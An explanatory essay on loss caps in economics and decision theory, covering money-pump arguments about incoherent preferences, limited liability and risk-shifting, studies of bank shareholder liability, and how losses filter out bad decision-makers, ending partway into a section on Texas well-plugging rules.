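# Limited liability, capped losses and the survival of imprudent or exploitable decision-makers

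## What it means to cap an agent's losses, and why a cap might protect poor choices

A loss cap is any rule that limits how much an agent (the person, firm or program that acts) or its principal (the party on whose behalf it acts, if there is one) can lose. Shareholders have one by law. A trader has one when the bank limits positions, and a shopping program has one when its owner gives it a prepaid balance. Caps are useful mostly because people would invest, delegate and experiment much less without them. But an old idea in economics and decision theory holds that losing money corrects bad decision-makers or gets rid of them. If so, a cap may allow some of them to survive without improving.

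The simplest bad decision-maker to reason about is the victim of a money pump, a series of trades that extracts a sure loss from an agent with inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap any of these for the one it likes better. It starts with A and 12 in cash. A trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent pays 1 each time. It now holds A again but has only 9 in cash. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and after four cycles the agent has no cash left. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the same kind of example, in which a dean sells a new professor three employment contracts in a cycle at $20 a swap.

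Many writers expect losses of this kind to eliminate such agents. This could happen in three ways, and a cap affects each differently.

One way losses can correct poor choices is through learning. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that pays $50 for each taxi ride from Berkeley to San Francisco to San Jose and back to Berkeley. Even an agent whose desires keep shifting may notice that it has spent $150 to end up where it started, and try something else. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Alchian (1950) described how firms learn more crudely, by trial and error and by copying whatever seems to have worked for others. For AI systems, the equivalent is further training. According to the survey of such studies in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Qiu and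 colleagues found that language models misapply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, and that training them on the predictions of a Bayesian model improved them dramatically.

A principal may also replace the agent. The taxi-riding agent may be content, but its programmers would rather not pay for the rides, and they can change it or switch it off. Investors have a similar power over firms. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe how an unsuccessful firm may fail to raise new capital and may even be unable to keep the capital it began with. A principal who can see the bills can act without understanding what is wrong with the agent.

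The last is ruin, which can happen without anyone noticing a mistake. A firm that funds its operations from past earnings fails when those earnings run out. Alchian writes that in markets "those who suffer losses disappear," and he gives the example of travelers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Soon the only travelers still moving are the ones on that road, even though they picked it by chance.

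### Coherent, exploitable, prudent

"Bad decision-maker" covers more than one fault, and much of the confusion about caps comes from running the faults together.

An agent is coherent if its preferences fit together as expected utility theory requires. On that theory the value of an act is a weighted sum: for each way the world might be, take how much the agent would like the result of the act, multiply by how likely the agent thinks that state is, and add up. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(s, a), where Cr is the agent's degree of belief in state s and U(s, a) is the utility of what act a brings about in that state. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out four conditions that are together enough for an agent to behave as if it maximized this sum:

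- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of some third thing replaces part of each.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, and keep B when that chance is large enough.

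The agent in the money pump breaks transitivity.

An agent is exploitable if it would accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards and better off in no respect. An agent is prudent if it gives possible losses their full expected weight, including rare large losses and losses that fall on other people.

An agent can have coherent preferences and still be imprudent. Suppose a fund manager cares only about their own pay, which is a tenth of any gain and no share of any loss. An investment gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 200 with probability 0.1. The expected result for everyone combined is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, but the manager's expected pay is +0.9, so the manager invests. The manager's preferences contain no cycle, and no trader can use them as a money pump, yet the manager is reckless with other people's money. *Coherent decisions imply consistent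 utilities* (2017), an essay defending expected utility, states that the mathematics leaves open whether to value someone else's happiness as much as one's own.

Incoherence also doesn't guarantee that anyone will exploit it. Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director is consistent, yet the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, like the agent with the emptying purse. Boards have long used majority voting in very competitive industries. To pump a board for money, an outsider would have to know about the cycle, want to exploit it, and be able to offer all three plans in the right order. Either that rarely happens, or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the occasional loss.

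### Limited liability and other caps

The most familiar loss cap is limited liability, the legal rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested in it. Suppose the owners put in 100, the company borrows 900, and its assets then fall in value from 1,000 to 700. The owners lose their 100, and the lenders, who recover only 700 of the 900 they are owed, bear the other 200 of the loss. If the company instead poisoned a river and owed more in damages than it had, the people harmed downstream would bear part of the loss as the lenders did, but without having agreed to the risk or charged interest for it.

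Limited liability is a liability cap. The larger loss still happens, but part of it falls on someone else. A shopping program's prepaid balance of 100 is a preventive cap. When the program tries to spend 101, the payment fails and the larger loss doesn't happen. The two caps may have different effects, even though both limit what the party behind the agent can lose.

### The argument in four steps

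Call an agent's settled way of choosing across situations its policy. The worry about caps can then be put as an argument:

1. Bad policies cost their holders money.
2. Those losses correct the policies or remove their holders.
3. A cap reduces the losses.
4. So a cap lets bad policies persist.

The argument sounds sensible and is probably right for some policies and some caps, but each step relies on an assumption. Philosophers have most strongly disputed the claim that bad policies cost money.

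### Do bad policies cost money?

One reply to the money pump is that an agent who knows all three offers in advance can escape it by reasoning backwards from the last. The agent would accept the final swap, since it would rather have A and be 1 poorer than keep B. Accepting the second swap therefore means ending up with A and being 3 poorer overall, whereas refusing means keeping C and having paid 1. The agent prefers C, so it stops after the first swap, having paid 1 for something it did prefer to A.

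Gustafsson accepts this reply and builds a better pump. The agent holds A. The trader first offers to take a payment of 1, leave the agent with A and stop trading. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if the agent refuses that too, to swap A for C at no charge. The agent would accept C at the last offer, so at the middle offer it is choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first offer it is therefore choosing between A less 1 and B, and it prefers A less 1. It pays 1 to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. The pump works because the agent looks ahead. And because the agent accepts the first offer, the argument doesn't depend on the agent trusting its own judgment after a string of mistakes, as some earlier versions do.

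Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, reaches a similar result without backward reasoning. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and her preferences among them are cyclic. She prefers making each of three swaps to not making it, whatever she does about the other two, so she makes all three and ends up with the same three pints and less money. This version applies more narrowly, as Dougherty admits, because it assumes that Jones's preferences between flavors stay the same however much ice cream she has, and that her choices don't influence one another.

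Gustafsson goes on to defend all four conditions of expected utility theory in this manner, though for continuity the argument is only "almost" a money pump. The agent there pays a fixed sum to avoid a vanishingly small chance of something terrible, and that isn't a sure loss. (Someone like this is, if anything, too careful.)

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to how writers on AI use such arguments. They often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent who is not an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than some available alternative in one respect and better in none. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet the four conditions, but it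 contains nothing about losing money. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they are not theorems, and they need assumptions that one can reject.

Thornley mainly challenges completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences might be unable to rank B against either A or A less a fee of 1. It might then swap A for B, and later B for A less 1, ending up worse off than it started. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps, and it can protect itself by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it will refuse A less 1 and keep B. Petersen (2023) has since developed a formal rule for sequential choice that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes from this that a rational agent need not maximize expected utility.

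The main question is whether an agent may let its past refusals guide its later choices. Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen, and on that assumption Thornley's rule looks arbitrary. Thornley, however, is asking what advanced AI systems will in fact do, and a system that gains by remembering what it turned down seems to have little reason not to. Thornley's approach therefore seems better for predicting losses.

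However, Thornley's defense of the rule assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, so the cyclic agent, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, is still vulnerable to exploitation. The dispute does show that "incoherent" is too broad a description of the policies that lose money, since only some incoherent agents are exploitable.

Another gap, between being exploitable and actually becoming poorer, matters more for the question of caps. Gustafsson wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, which requires only that a money pump be possible, and says outright that the argument isn't meant to show that such preferences are likely to have bad effects. An exploitable agent becomes poorer only if it meets actual exploiters, or at least an environment that happens to present the trades in the wrong order. *Agency and Coherence*, a short and avowedly speculative essay,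 illustrates this with a population of simple replicators. In a world of inanimate matter, the incoherent ones fall into traps only when traps happen to turn up, but if the world also contains coherent agents, they become a resource for others to hunt.

The reckless fund manager's policy loses a great deal of money, but none of it is the manager's. For imprudent agents, the first premise is true only where someone makes them bear the losses they cause.

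### What the rest of the argument assumes

The second premise, that losses correct or remove agents, holds only if the loss reaches someone who can act on it or is large enough to ruin the agent. Something better must also be within reach. *Some existing selection theorems* notes that we should expect selection to remove dominated strategies only if the process can find the strategies that dominate them. Learning is difficult too, because the agent in the money pump thought each swap was worth the price. To learn anything, it must look at the whole cycle of swaps and care that its money is gone. Bales points out that the effort spent repairing an AI system's preferences could have gone into teaching it finance, which might protect it better against people who know the market. Arbital allows for a related exception, an inconsistency so harmless that no one would bother to remove it.

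The third premise, that a cap reduces the losses, depends on whose losses are counted and whether they exceed the cap. A liability cap changes who pays but not the total loss. A cap also has no effect on losses that stay below it. If the cap is 100 and each circle of the pump costs the agent 3, the first 33 circles cost 99 with or without the cap. If the agent instead faced a single loss of 1,000, the cap would limit what the agent pays to 100.

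Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion can fail, because a cap may speed up ruin. With a budget of 3 instead of 12, the cyclic agent goes broke after one cycle instead of four. A small budget protects a bad policy only if someone refills it, just as a fuel tanker following Alchian's travelers would keep them going on any road. The agent's survival then depends on whether the person paying for the refills checks how the money was spent.

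Bad results under a cap can also come from agents who are choosing coherently. An owner who keeps the gains and bears only part of the losses may choose a riskier course for that reason alone, which economists call risk-shifting, and would abandon it if the cap were removed. From outside, this can look identical to the survival of a bad policy, since both lead to more gambles and more losses for other people. The two cases need different remedies, because removing imprudent agents won't help if the agents taking the gambles have calculated correctly.

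## How a capped loss makes a consistent agent take more risk

Suppose a company owes its lenders D and turns out to be worth V when the debt falls due. If V is more than D, the owner repays the lenders and keeps V − D. If V is less than D, the lenders take everything and the owner gets nothing, but limited liability means the lenders can't make the owner pay the shortfall. So the owner receives max(V − D, 0), and the lenders receive the rest.

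Now suppose the debt is 100 and the owner can choose between two projects. The safe one pays 110 for certain. The risky one pays 180 or nothing with equal chance, an average of 90.

| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the company | 110 | 90 |
| Lenders expect | 100 | 50 |
| Owner expects | 10 | 40 |

The risky project leaves the owner with 80 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 40. An owner who maximizes expected money will take it, even though it makes the owner and the lenders together 20 poorer.

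Without limited liability, the same owner would choose the safe project. If the risky project failed, the owner would have to pay 100 personally, so its expected payoff would be ½ × 80 − ½ × 100 = −10, while the safe project would still pay 10. Removing the cap changes the choice even though the owner's tastes, beliefs and ability to reason stay the same.

The standard account of this effect, called risk-shifting, comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*. They asked why nobody runs a large corporation by putting in a small amount of their own money and borrowing the rest. They argued that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000, because that owner would go after long shots, keeping most of the gains and leaving the creditors with most of the losses. They compared it to playing poker with borrowed money when one's own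 liability is limited to a small stake.

Jensen and Meckling also split the owner's gain into two parts:

owner's gain = lenders' loss − fall in the company's value

In the example, the project takes 50 from the lenders and wastes 20, so the owner gains 30. A project that wastes money can still benefit the owner if it takes more from the lenders than it wastes. Lenders who expect this will charge for it, but once they have lent, the owner still prefers the risky project. Fama and Miller had given a similar numerical example in 1972 and thought such conflicts were probably unimportant in practice. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question, and it has been hard to answer.

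### The owner's stake as an option

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. The owner of an indebted company in effect holds one, because paying D when the debt falls due buys the company back from the lenders. The owner will pay only if the company is worth more than D. Jensen and Meckling drew on Black and Scholes, who had worked out how to price options, and on the economist Robert Merton, who applied the same reasoning to company debt in *On the pricing of corporate debt* (1973). In *Model Mind* (2004), an interview in CFA Magazine, Merton called the owner's stake and the call option "isomorphic," meaning they have the same mathematical structure.

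Uncertainty makes an option more valuable, because its holder benefits from good outcomes and can walk away from bad ones. A project that pays 150 or 70 with equal chance pays 110 on average, the same as the safe project, so this time the gamble doesn't lower the expected total. But the wider spread of results alone raises the owner's expected payoff from 10 to 25 and lowers the lenders' from 100 to 85.

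Another way of writing the owner's payoff separates out the cap:

max(V − D, 0) = (V − D) + max(D − V, 0)

The first term on the right is what the owner would get with unlimited liability. The second is the shortfall that the lenders absorb, which is what the cap is worth to the owner. The cap is worth nothing with the safe project, because the company always pays its debts. With the risky project it is worth 100 half the time, or 50 on average, which turns an expected loss of 10 into an expected gain of 40 and leads the owner to choose that project.

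In finance the second term is a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price. Merton showed in 1977 that deposit insurance also has this form. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) explains that a bank can therefore make its insurance more valuable by taking more risk.

### Why firms near failure gamble most

How strongly a cap tempts the owner depends on how much the owner still has to lose. Keep the same two projects and vary the debt:

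| Debt | Owner expects from the safe project | Owner expects from the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 |
| 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 10 | 40 |
| 110 | 0 | 35 |

An owner with no debt bears the whole loss and takes the safe project. The two projects are equally attractive at a debt of 40, and above that the owner prefers the risky one. At a debt of 110, the safe project earns just enough to repay the lenders, so the owner gets nothing from it and prefers any gamble with some chance of paying more than 110, even a terrible one. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. For example, a gamble that pays 180 with a probability of one in ten, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of only 18, but it is worth 7 to this owner.

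*The Buck Stops Where?*, by Noe and Smith, describes Tri-State Paving, a small Californian contractor whose owners, facing bankruptcy, drove to Las Vegas to gamble with the company's liquid assets. They could keep the firm if they won and would be no worse off than before if they lost. Their creditors took legal action.

Most firms in trouble are less blatant, partly because loan contracts often forbid such gambles. But some gambles are hard to forbid. Noe and Smith give the example of a firm that saves money by hiring mediocre risk managers, who can handle routine situations but perhaps not a complicated emergency. This raises profits in most years, but it also raises the chance of a huge loss. A lender would find it very difficult to write a contract that forbids mediocre hiring, or to prove afterwards that the hiring was a gamble.

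(Extra risk isn't always bad for everyone else. Noe and Smith point out that firms may invest too little in innovation when others can copy the results, and that limited liability may push them back towards projects that are risky but worth doing.)

### What else the owner loses by failing

The example so far assumes that the owner's interest in the company ends on the day the debt falls due, but most owners expect to go on making profits after that. Suppose those future profits are worth F to the owner, who loses them if the company fails. The safe project is then worth 10 + F, because the company is sure to survive. The risky project is worth 40 + ½F, because the company survives only half the time. The two are equal when F is 60, and above that the owner prefers the safe project, even with limited liability.

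More generally, suppose a gamble adds G to the owner's expected payoff today and fails with probability p. The owner will turn it down if pF is greater than G. In the example, G is 30 and p is one half, so the threshold for F is 60. If a gamble adds only 1 and has a one in a hundred chance of failure, F must be more than 100 to deter the owner. Future profits therefore protect much less against tail losses, which are large and rare, than against fairly likely failures. The firm with the mediocre risk managers may find the saving worthwhile even if it expects large future profits.

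Banks are the usual example. A bank that fails loses its charter, or license to operate, which can be very valuable when there are few competitors. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this to explain why American deposit insurance seemed to work well for most of its first fifty years, with major problems appearing only in the early 1980s. Banks paid a fixed rate for the insurance however much risk they took, so it should have encouraged recklessness from the start. Keeley argued that growing competition had made charters less valuable, so banks had less to lose and took more risk, both by buying riskier assets and by holding less capital.

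In a 1988 working paper, Keeley tested this on data from 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986 and found that measures of risk rose as charter values fell. Jokipii (2009) lists several later studies that also find that banks with valuable charters are less risky. The pattern fits the theory well, but it is a correlation, and competition may also have made banks riskier in other ways, for instance by making safe loans less profitable.

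### Do failing banks really gamble?

The evidence is mixed on the option view's prediction about firms near failure. Brewer (1992) studied American savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans and failed in large numbers in the 1980s. When poorly capitalized ones took on riskier assets, their share prices rose, as we would expect if shareholders in a weak firm own something like an option and investors know it.

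Ben-David and colleagues instead studied how troubled American banks behaved in two periods that each included a banking crisis, 1985 to 1994 and 2005 to 2014. They counted a bank as distressed in any quarter when it ranked in the worst tenth both for capital relative to assets and for closeness to default. If the temptation to gamble dominated, these banks should have borrowed more and taken more risk.

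On average, distressed banks reduced their risk. Outside the crises, they increased their ratio of capital to assets by about 0.8 percentage points over the next year, and by less during the crises. They closed branches, cut dividends and shrank their workforces. Their earnings became less volatile and their share of bad loans fell. Even the banks that went on to fail were mostly shrinking in the quarters before, but losses depleted their capital faster than they could shrink, and most of them raised no new equity.

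These findings are compatible with Brewer's. A rising share price shows that shareholders would gain from more risk, but managers may not want it and regulators may not allow it. Ben-David and colleagues measure the combined effect of these pressures, so the banks might have cut their risks further without the incentive to take more. A minority of banks may also have gambled even if the average bank cut its risks. Some risks don't show up in a bank's accounts, although the study gives reasons to doubt that distressed banks were generally cutting visible risks while adding hidden ones. Together, the findings suggest that the incentive is real but that other pressures often outweigh it, at least in a heavily supervised industry.

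### Bank shareholders with double liability

Comparing similar firms whose owners have different caps would help show what the cap itself does. American banks before the 1930s come close to allowing this comparison. Shareholders in most of them had "double liability." If the bank failed, someone who held a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and then have to pay the bank's creditors up to $100 more. Some states instead gave shareholders in their state-regulated banks ordinary limited liability.

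An extra payment on failure discourages risk in the same way as the loss of future profits. If the owner in the example must pay L when the company fails, the risky project is worth 40 − ½L to the owner, and the safe project is worth more once L is above 60.

*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks under limited and double liability during the Great Depression. It paired parts of six limited-liability states with parts of six neighboring double-liability states, such as Connecticut with Massachusetts and Alabama with Georgia. The two sides of each of the eight pairs were in the same Federal Reserve district and had banks of similar size and similar failure rates among nationally regulated banks. A bank counted as distressed if it closed permanently or temporarily, was taken over by another bank, or had to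 raise new capital to repair its losses.

Between 1929 and February 1933, just under 29% of the double-liability banks got into distress, against 37% of the limited-liability banks. The distress rate was thus 8.4 percentage points, or 29%, higher under limited liability, and it was higher in all eight pairs. If liability made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. Limited-liability banks were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over, a common way of dealing with troubled banks at the time.

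This evidence is especially useful because the double-liability payment came only after a bank had failed. The payment couldn't have saved that bank, so if double liability prevented failures, it must have done so by changing how people behaved beforehand. Capital that a bank already holds, by contrast, can absorb losses and keep it open even if its managers behave no differently.

It is less clear exactly what they did differently. The two groups had similar levels of debt and cash in 1928, so any additional risk must have been less visible, either in the quality of the loans or in gambles that banks took after their first losses. Aldunate and colleagues infer this risk from the failures rather than observing it. The recorded reasons for closures do suggest bad lending, since the extra closures came mostly from loans that borrowers hadn't repaid on time, and withdrawals by worried depositors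 contributed only about 30% as much.

Limited-liability states may also simply have had worse banks or worse laws. Aldunate and colleagues used nationally regulated banks, whose shareholders had double liability everywhere, to check for differences in local economic conditions. The estimated effect grew to 10 percentage points but became less certain, with about a one in ten probability of arising by chance. When they adjusted for all the other regulatory differences they had measured, the effect fell to 6.3 points. They suspect this is an underestimate because they used five extra variables to describe only twelve states. They may be right, but twelve states is also a small sample for the main result.

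Aldunate and colleagues also considered whether riskier bankers had sought out limited liability. If so, the cap might have changed who the bankers were rather than how they behaved. In some states, a bank could escape double liability by choosing a state charter over a national one. The researchers therefore looked separately at banks with too little capital to qualify for a national charter, which had no such choice, and found similar effects. This favors the explanation that the cap changed bankers' behavior, although it can't rule out differences in who became a banker in each state to begin with.

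Other studies have found different results. Aldunate and colleagues report that Grossman, using state-level data from 1892 to 1930, found more failures under limited liability in normal times but fewer during crises, and that Mitchener found no significant relationship in county data from the Depression. In Canada, where double liability disappeared gradually after 1934, Grodecka and Kotidis found that weaker liability need not lead to more risk, because depositors kept banks in check, according to Central Banking's *Weaker shareholder liability need not mean more risk-taking*. The Depression study by Aldunate and colleagues deserves more weight than the earlier American work because it matches individual banks more carefully, but it doesn't settle the question.

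The study's result may also depend on who owned banks at the time. In Aldunate's summary, the suggested explanation is that bank managers in the 1920s were usually large shareholders, so the people making the loans faced the extra payment themselves. Doubling the liability of a modern shareholder with a few hundred shares and no say in lending might have little effect.

### Bankers and their wives' property

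*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) examines New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new laws were changing the treatment of married women's property. Under the old rules, a husband's creditors could generally claim the wealth his wife had brought to the marriage. The new laws protected that wealth, but only for couples who married after they came into force. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have quite different amounts to lose, depending on when they had married.

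Banks whose managers had married after a law borrowed more relative to their capital. They made more risky loans and more fraudulent ones, and were slower to admit losses. In the long depression from 1873 to 1878 they lost more capital and more deposits. The banks' lending therefore gives this study direct evidence of the kind of behavior that the Depression study has to infer.

Recently married bankers may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with the law. They are likely to be younger and may have less experience of bad times. But the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most, which youth alone wouldn't easily explain. The managers of these banks also had a great deal of personal control, so the results apply more to owner-managers than to the shareholders of a large modern corporation.

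Making bankers personally liable also has a drawback, because a banker who could lose their house may turn down good loans along with bad ones. *Choosing To Fail* (Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee, 2026) links substantial personal liability to bankers closing their banks voluntarily and in good order before things get worse, which is the reverse of gambling for resurrection. But it also finds that such liability makes banks cut lending more sharply in a downturn.

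### Reckless but consistent

The owner who chooses the risky project is maximizing expected utility, even though the choice gives up a company worth 110 for one worth 90. So is the fund manager who shares in gains but not in losses. The formula max(V − D, 0) assigns one number to every outcome, and the owner ranks projects by the average of that number. This ranking can't contain a cycle, because if A has a higher average than B, and B has a higher average than C, then A has a higher average than C. It also satisfies the other three conditions of expected utility theory. The owner is unusual in preferring spread-out results when the debt is high, but expected utility theory permits that preference.

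We can check this by trying to pump the owner for money. The owner would pay a trader up to 30 out of their own pocket to swap the safe project for the risky one, but would have to receive at least 30 to swap back. The trader therefore can't sell the owner the reverse swap, and trading stops after one exchange. The owner has lost nothing by their own standards, though someone watching only the value of the company might think the owner was easy to exploit.

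The owner and the lenders together end up with less than they could have had. If the lenders paid the owner 40 to choose the safe project, the owner would finish with 50 instead of 40, and the lenders would expect 60 instead of 50. Without such a deal, both sides miss an outcome they would prefer, even though neither has inconsistent preferences. A firm's wastefulness is therefore poor evidence that anyone in it is incoherent.

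Capped losses also affect who can be expected to correct excessive risk-taking. In *Bank Governance*, Becht, Bolton and Röell (2026) argue that before the 2008 financial crisis, shareholders, boards and managers were together shifting risk onto lenders and taxpayers, and that commentators were wrong to blame a conflict between shareholders and managers. They conclude that reforms that aligned managers' pay more closely with shareholders' interests, such as paying part of it in deferred shares, made the problem worse. If they are right, the shareholders and boards who might have replaced a reckless manager did not want to, because the manager was doing what they wanted.

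So moral hazard can explain why an agent with capped losses is reckless, but it gives no reason by itself to expect that agent to have cyclic preferences or to fall for a money pump. An owner with limited liability may also be incoherent, but the payoff formula doesn't make this more likely. A theory that caps cause incoherence would need another mechanism, such as the survival of agents who would otherwise have gone broke. If the owner in the example becomes liable for another 70, the safe project immediately becomes the better choice, but an agent with cyclic preferences would still have them after such a change and could lose more.

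## Losses as a filter that removes bad decision-makers

Making an agent liable for more of its losses may limit how long it can act on cyclic preferences, even though it doesn't correct them. An agent that pays for more of its mistakes runs out of money sooner. Exposure to loss therefore removes people who suffer losses, as well as deterring those who foresee them.

In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) complain that economics has studied how "skin in the game", or exposure to harm from one's own decisions, deters bad decisions, but has neglected how it removes bad decision-makers. They point out that a bad driver faces the same dangers as everyone else on the road, and so eventually leaves the road and can no longer kill people there. An unskilled forecaster who had to bet on their own forecasts would eventually go bankrupt. If someone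 shields the forecaster from losses, the forecaster can keep making bad forecasts, and other people will keep taking risks based on them.

Their favorite rule comes from Hammurabi's 3,800-year-old code. If a house collapsed and killed its owner, the builder was to be put to death. This deters a dishonest builder from skimping on the foundations, where an inspector is least likely to notice. It also prevents an incompetent builder, who thought the foundations were fine, from building another house.

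Taleb and Sandis describe removal as an "absorbing state," which in probability theory is a state that a process can enter but never leave, like having no money in a casino that gives no credit. If a fund manager with no stake in the fund makes a ruinous bet, only the investors end up in that state. A manager who has put their own savings into the fund is ruined too, and can't go on to ruin other investors.

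The driving example also shows that such a filter can be crude. A crash that removes a bad driver may also kill a careful one, and many bad drivers never die in a crash.

### Crooks and fools

Taleb and Sandis distinguish "crooks of randomness" from people who are fooled by it. A crook, such as a reckless fund manager, understands the odds and arranges to keep the gains while someone else bears the losses. A fool sincerely misjudges the odds or mistakes luck for skill. Skin in the game stops crooks fairly quickly, because the gamble no longer pays. It takes longer to stop fools, because they stop only when their losses force them out.

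A penalty deters only people who expect to incur it, so it doesn't deter fools. A forecaster who is certain of being right will accept almost any penalty for being wrong. Taleb and Sandis cite research by Malmendier and Tate on overconfident chief executives, who invest heavily in their own companies and may take more risk as a result. Exposure to losses makes these executives more likely to ruin themselves without making them careful.

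The agent in the money pump is one of the fools, because it accepts every swap even though no cap limits what it loses in fees. Unless it learns or somebody repairs it, it will keep swapping until its money runs out.

People can be a mixture of the two. A manager who profits from a foolish belief has little reason to examine it. Having to share the losses might lead that manager to question the belief as well as act more cautiously.

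Removal works badly, however, if it is the only thing the agent has to fear. Taleb and Sandis model an agent who takes a share of the profits in good years, pays nothing in bad years and loses the job after the first bad one. Simplified slightly, the agent's expected total pay is

γ × E⁺ × F / (1 − F)

where γ is the agent's share, E⁺ is the average profit in a good year and F is the chance that a year is good. The last part, F / (1 − F), is the expected number of good years before the first bad one. The size of the loss in the bad year doesn't appear anywhere.

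Suppose the agent's share is a tenth. One strategy earns 10 in nine years out of ten and loses 20 in the other, for an average gain of 7 a year. A second earns 10 in 99 years out of 100 and loses 2,000 in the other, for an average loss of about 10 a year. Before the first loss, the agent can expect nine good years and total pay of 9 from the first strategy, but 99 good years and total pay of 99 from the second. A crook will choose the second. Fools choose at random, and those who happen to choose the second would keep their jobs for an average of 100 years instead of 10 if only a loss could end them. In the meantime, investors may give them more money to manage. Taleb and Sandis give the example of IndyMac, an American lender that failed in the subprime crisis, whose risks kept growing until the losses came.

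### Selection without understanding

Taleb and Sandis exaggerate how far economists have neglected the way losses remove decision-makers, since Alchian built a theory on it in 1950. In his theory, a firm's survival depends only on whether it makes a profit. A profitable firm may have calculated carefully, copied a neighbor or tossed a coin, and an observer may later credit it with foresight.

This means that an industry can change even if no firm in it does. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully reports in a survey that it has kept the same number of workers. Firms that use less labor per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and average labor per machine falls. Alchian used this example to warn economists that asking businesspeople about their decisions could not settle whether a theory of the market was right.

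But to survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, who may be terrible. Alchian wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits." Survivors may also be lucky. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would be playing after a thousand years. A business that has lasted a century may therefore have had no special skill. To judge whether it did, we would need to know how many similar businesses started and what risks they took.

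Alchian's theory is about profits and has little to do with harm to others. A firm that poisons a river and never pays for the damage counts as a success if it is profitable, and its rivals may copy it. Taleb and Sandis add that it matters who bears the loss, because the filter can only remove firms for costs they have to pay themselves.

### What a filter needs

Suppose an industry has 50 careful firms and 50 careless ones. Each year, 5% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones run out of money and close. After five years, about 39 careful firms and 16 careless ones remain, so the careless share has fallen from half to less than a third. Losses filter out careless firms here because the example makes some convenient assumptions.

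Filtering by losses assumes that firms keep the same policies from year to year. If every firm instead tossed a coin each January to decide whether to be careful that year, closing the firms that lost money the year before would punish them, but about half of the remaining firms would still be careless.

The effect of losses also depends on whether new firms adopt the survivors' policies. Suppose a new firm, equally likely to be careful or careless, opens whenever an old one closes. The share of careless firms settles at one in five, because careless firms then open as fast as they close. If new firms instead copy survivors picked at random, the careless policy gradually dies out. Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity.

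The example also assumes that a firm's losses depend on its policies. If a recession closed careful and careless firms at the same rate, the mix of firms would stay the same. It would also stay the same if somebody else always bore the careless firms' losses, and it would change very slowly if those losses came once a century.

Lastly, the filter is weaker when someone rescues the losers. If someone refills the accounts of half the careless firms that run out of money each year, only 10% of careless firms close each year. After five years, about 30 are left instead of 16, and they still make up 43% of all surviving firms.

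The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied an economy in which such rescues were routine. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its spending from its own resources or shut down. Kornai saw that state-owned firms under socialism usually had a soft one, because they could count on subsidies, tax relief or easy credit when they made losses. A manager who expects a rescue has less reason to cut costs and more reason to get on well with officials. A soft budget constraint therefore weakens both deterrence and removal, whereas a surprise rescue would weaken only removal, at least the first time.

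Authorities can sometimes rescue a firm by not enforcing its obligations. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes American gas and coal companies whose cleanup obligations are so large that enforcing them could force the companies into liquidation. Regulators seem to hold back because they fear that taxpayers would then have to deal with the abandoned wells and mines, so a company in this position can make itself harder to remove by owing more.

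### The Texas insurance requirement

The best evidence that a loss cap can keep bad firms in business comes from Texas. Oil and gas wells need to be plugged at the end of their lives, or they may contaminate groundwater. A small producer could avoid the expense of plugging a well by closing the company and leaving the well to the state. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it doesn't have enough money to pay what a court might order.

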